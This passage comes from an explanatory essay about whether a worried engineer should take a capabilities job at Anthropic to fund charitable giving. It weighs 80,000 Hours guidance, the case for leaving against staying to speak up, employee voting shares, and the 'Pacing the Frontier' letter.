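According to the guide, these jobs suit people who understand AI risk very well, question the effects of their own work and aren't easily swayed by social pressure. Other places to work on reducing AI risk include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, think tanks and universities. People who mainly want to learn could also join AI companies that don't advance the frontier.

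Our engineer falls in the fifth row. She thinks the company endangers everyone, so she doesn't meet the trust condition, and the guide advises her to stay away. It also says that if she believes the work is harmful overall, common-sense morality gives her a strong reason not to do it herself, even if someone else would.

### Leaving, or staying and speaking up

80,000 Hours reports that some people think it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. On this view, an employee who does capabilities work should leave, whatever she does with her pay. In the week of the listing, some safety advocates published an open letter urging the rejection of what they called Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Critics could say the same of an employee's plan to get rich and donate, since she would be excusing a present danger by pointing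 to future good.

Leaving has practical benefits too. The company loses some of the employee's work, at least until it replaces her, and people may listen to someone who has given up a lot of money. Critics can add that her donations make the company look better. Anthropic can point to billions in promised gifts when it recruits, and a graduate with doubts about AI may find its offer easier to accept because so many of his future colleagues are generous.

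Defenders of staying argue that worried employees can change a company from inside. 80,000 Hours says they can act as its "conscience" by raising complaints, reporting wrongdoing or, if necessary, resigning in protest. It doubts that this would work in many cases and warns that it could backfire, so it treats influence as a possible bonus rather than a main reason to join. It also says that criticism carries far more weight when it comes from someone who is very good at her job. This creates a conflict for a capabilities engineer, who gains influence by doing the work she worries about.

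Anthropic employees who pledge shares to charity also gain some formal influence over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which has no financial value but carries votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz says these votes are allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. By his account, employees and founders acting together can overrule the trust that elects most of the company's directors. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary questions, so employees can't outvote them no matter how much they pledge.

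The July 2026 employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* relied on influence that donations can't buy. When people who build the models say that development is going too fast, the public can't easily dismiss them as ignorant, and their company can't ignore them as easily as outsiders because it needs their work. A trader who gives $350,000 to a campaign can pay to spread such a letter, but she can't sign it as an employee. Two months later, Amodei published an essay in favour of slower progress under a very similar title, though that doesn't prove the letter changed his mind. Anthropic's change of plans was also limited. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

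When few employees dare to sign a letter, each signature adds more than it would if many had signed, but each signer is also more likely to lose her job. An engineer who took her job to fund donations would then be risking all her future giving, so the more she planned to donate, the stronger her excuse for keeping quiet.
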